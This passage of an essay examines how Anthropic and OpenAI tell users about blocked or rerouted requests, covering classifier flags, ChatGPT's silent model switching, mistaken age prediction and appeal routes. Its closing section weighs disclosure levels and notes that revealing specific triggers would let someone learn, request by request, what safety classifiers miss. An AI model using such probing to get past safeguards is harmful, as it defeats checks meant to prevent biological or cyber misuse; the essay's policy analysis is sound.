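People who use Claude through another company's product may be told less about why a request was blocked. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) explains that the API by default blocks a flagged request and returns a reason with a category to the developer's software. The developer decides whether to show this information to the user. Even in Anthropic's own programming tool, Claude Code, the testers had to search a separate log to find out which model had answered.

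Newer Opus models have similar safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that the company also considers "a range of account trust signals", but doesn't list them. Two people who send the same request might therefore get different labels, and neither could find out why from the published categories.

### Switching models in ChatGPT

OpenAI had faced similar complaints nine months before Fable's release. On 2 September 2025 it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon pass some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a model that reasons for longer before it answers, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI said such models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

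Later that month, subscribers noticed that ChatGPT was changing models mid-conversation without telling them. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that they couldn't turn the feature off. One complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers" and a model menu that was only for show.

Willison (2025) quotes the reply from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who said OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics". A model designed for such topics could then respond with extra care. Turley compared this to the way ChatGPT already passed difficult questions to a reasoning model, and said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

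That last point offers little protection, since a user has to suspect a switch before she thinks to ask. The category had also broadened from acute distress to anything sensitive or emotional. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, one user's technical review found that the system often redirected harmless personal messages, as well as questions about the chatbot's personality or awareness. That is one person's analysis, but OpenAI's users had little other information.

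Unlike Anthropic's hidden safeguard, the switch was supposed to help the person it affected. Discretion may have been reasonable, because someone who is upset might not want to read that a program has classified her as distressed. Turley's statement didn't include this argument, and it would not explain why ChatGPT hid the change from people who had written a harmless personal message. A label showing which model had answered, like the one Claude's users now see, would have revealed the switch without mentioning users' feelings.

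OpenAI has since introduced more notices for other kinds of requests. When its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex was new, the company passed suspicious cybersecurity requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* stated that only a test version of one program displayed a message about this, and that others would follow within days. For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced additional automatic checks that can delay or withhold an answer. It promised not to use the button for retrying with a faster model to switch models silently.

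According to the first version of the help page, from June 2026, the content of a request or answer could trigger these checks, as could a large number of recent requests that the system classified as risky. In the second case, OpenAI warned, the checks might temporarily apply to every request from the account, whatever its subject. Someone might then wait longer for a recipe because she had asked about network security the day before. The notice about additional checks would not mention this. An older notice, which cited "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", at least indicated the subject and the role of her earlier conversations.

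The later version, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer lists the triggers. It still clarifies that a notice about additional checks doesn't by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation of its rules.

### Adults labelled as under 18

In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting whether the owner of a ChatGPT account is a minor. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day its owner is active, patterns of use over time, and her stated age. The current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics she talks about. If the prediction is uncertain, the system treats her as a minor.

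An account with this label gets stricter limits on violent content, sexual or romantic role play and extreme beauty ideals, among other topics. These settings have been called ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version also avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings.

Some adults, including paying subscribers, were soon given the restricted version, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. The article's guesses at the cause are new accounts, late-night use and questions about subjects that interest teenagers. These guesses are reasonable given OpenAI's list of signals, but users cannot confirm which signal counted against them. The Reddit users who got no explanation for a removed post were in a similar position.

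OpenAI's system also misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. With roughly 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million people.

This figure doesn't show how often the system mislabels adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors and the system recognises 88 of them. If it also labels 5% of the 900 adults as minors, 45 of the 133 people with the label are adults, or about a third. If it mislabels 1% of adults, nine of the 97 people with the label are adults. Because OpenAI prefers the stricter settings in doubtful cases, it accepts more of these errors in order to miss fewer minors.

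When an updated prediction moves an adult's account to the teen version, OpenAI sends her an email and a prompt in ChatGPT, but doesn't tell her which signals led to the label. She can remove the label by proving her age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting her age.

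### What a correction can replace

For most adults mislabelled as minors, an identity check is probably more useful than a reason. If OpenAI told a 30-year-old woman that her account looked like a teenager's because it was new and she mostly used it in the evening, she could do little with the information, since she already knows the label is wrong. An identity document settles the question without anyone having to understand the classifier. Students accused of using AI and borrowers refused loans have no comparable proof.

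However, the check burdens the people whom the system has mislabelled. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," one user wrote. Another threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for one. They had to either give more personal data to a company they hadn't chosen or accept restrictions meant for children. People without a valid document or a camera may have fewer options. A selfie alone may only produce a second estimate of age, so someone who looks young could be mislabelled again.

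Recourse also corrects errors in only one direction. An adult who loses access to a topic will complain, but a 15-year-old boy mistaken for an adult has no reason to. And if the system mislabels night-shift workers because of their hours, each can remove the label from her own account. But without reasons or published error rates by group, none can see that the others have the same problem.

The procedures for mistaken blocks offer users less than the age check does. Anthropic invites feedback and OpenAI has a thumbs-down button. This feedback helps the companies improve their classifiers, but it doesn't get an individual request reconsidered. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program can lift some restrictions for people and organisations with legitimate work in these fields. Under these programs, Anthropic judges the applicant instead of labelling the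 request. Applying may be worthwhile for a vaccine laboratory, but not for a student with a single question.

OpenAI also lets users appeal against warnings about their accounts. A discussion on its forum, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, concerns a subscriber who was apparently building a web page editor. A reply recommended an appeal but noted that details of what the system had detected may not always be available. Without them, the subscriber can deny the accusation but can't explain the activity that caused it. A reviewer who sees the activity may correct the mistake anyway. If the reviewer doesn't, the subscriber learns nothing that would help with a second appeal. The legal rights to an explanation may not help either, since a warning about a chatbot account rarely affects someone as seriously as a refused loan.

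### Notice, category or specific trigger

How much a company discloses affects both the gardening club's newsletter editor and someone who is looking for help with a weapon. The examples in the table are invented:

| Disclosure | What the editor reads | What she can do | What a person with bad intentions learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | An answer that looks normal | Nothing | Possibly nothing |
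| Notice | "Another model answered this request." | Treat the answer with more caution, or ask elsewhere | That a classifier flagged the request |
| Category | "We flagged this request as biology." | Compare the label with the published rules and report an error | Which classifier flagged it |
| Specific trigger | "We flagged the article on poisonous plants in your file." | See at once where the label came from | What the classifier reacts to |

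The case for withholding reasons is strongest for the specific detail that triggered a block. Knowing it would let the editor understand the mistake in seconds, but it would also let someone else learn, request by request, what the classifier misses. Lenders have the same worry about applicants who know how a score works, but in biology or cybersecurity a single request that gets past the classifier could do far more harm than one bad loan. An honest user also loses less by not knowing the trigger if a capable model still answers her.

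The argument is much weaker against naming the category. Anthropic publishes its categories, so someone who asks about malware and gets an answer from Opus 4.8 can easily guess which one applied. The editor can't guess, because her request had nothing to do with biology, so naming the category helps her more than it helps someone with bad intentions. Categories can be too broad to help, as with the student's question about vaccines, but a company can improve them without exposing its classifier. If the label had read "Biology, which we currently block almost entirely," the student would have known in June that nobody suspected her of anything.

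A simple notice is the easiest option to defend. It confirms that a classifier reacted, and Anthropic argued in June that this alone forces a company to block more harmless requests. But without a notice, users can't judge any answer on the subject, including those no classifier affected. OpenAI's example is harder because its switch between models was meant to protect people, and a blunt message might hurt them. Still, naming the model would have been enough.

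A company could also give the specific trigger to someone other than the user. In the credit case, the EU's Court of Justice let an authority or a court examine a trade secret that the applicant might not see. An independent reviewer could look at the newsletter, the article on poisonous plants and the classifier's output, and tell the editor only that the label was wrong. She would get her correction without learning how the classifier works, but she would have to trust the reviewer instead of checking the label herself.
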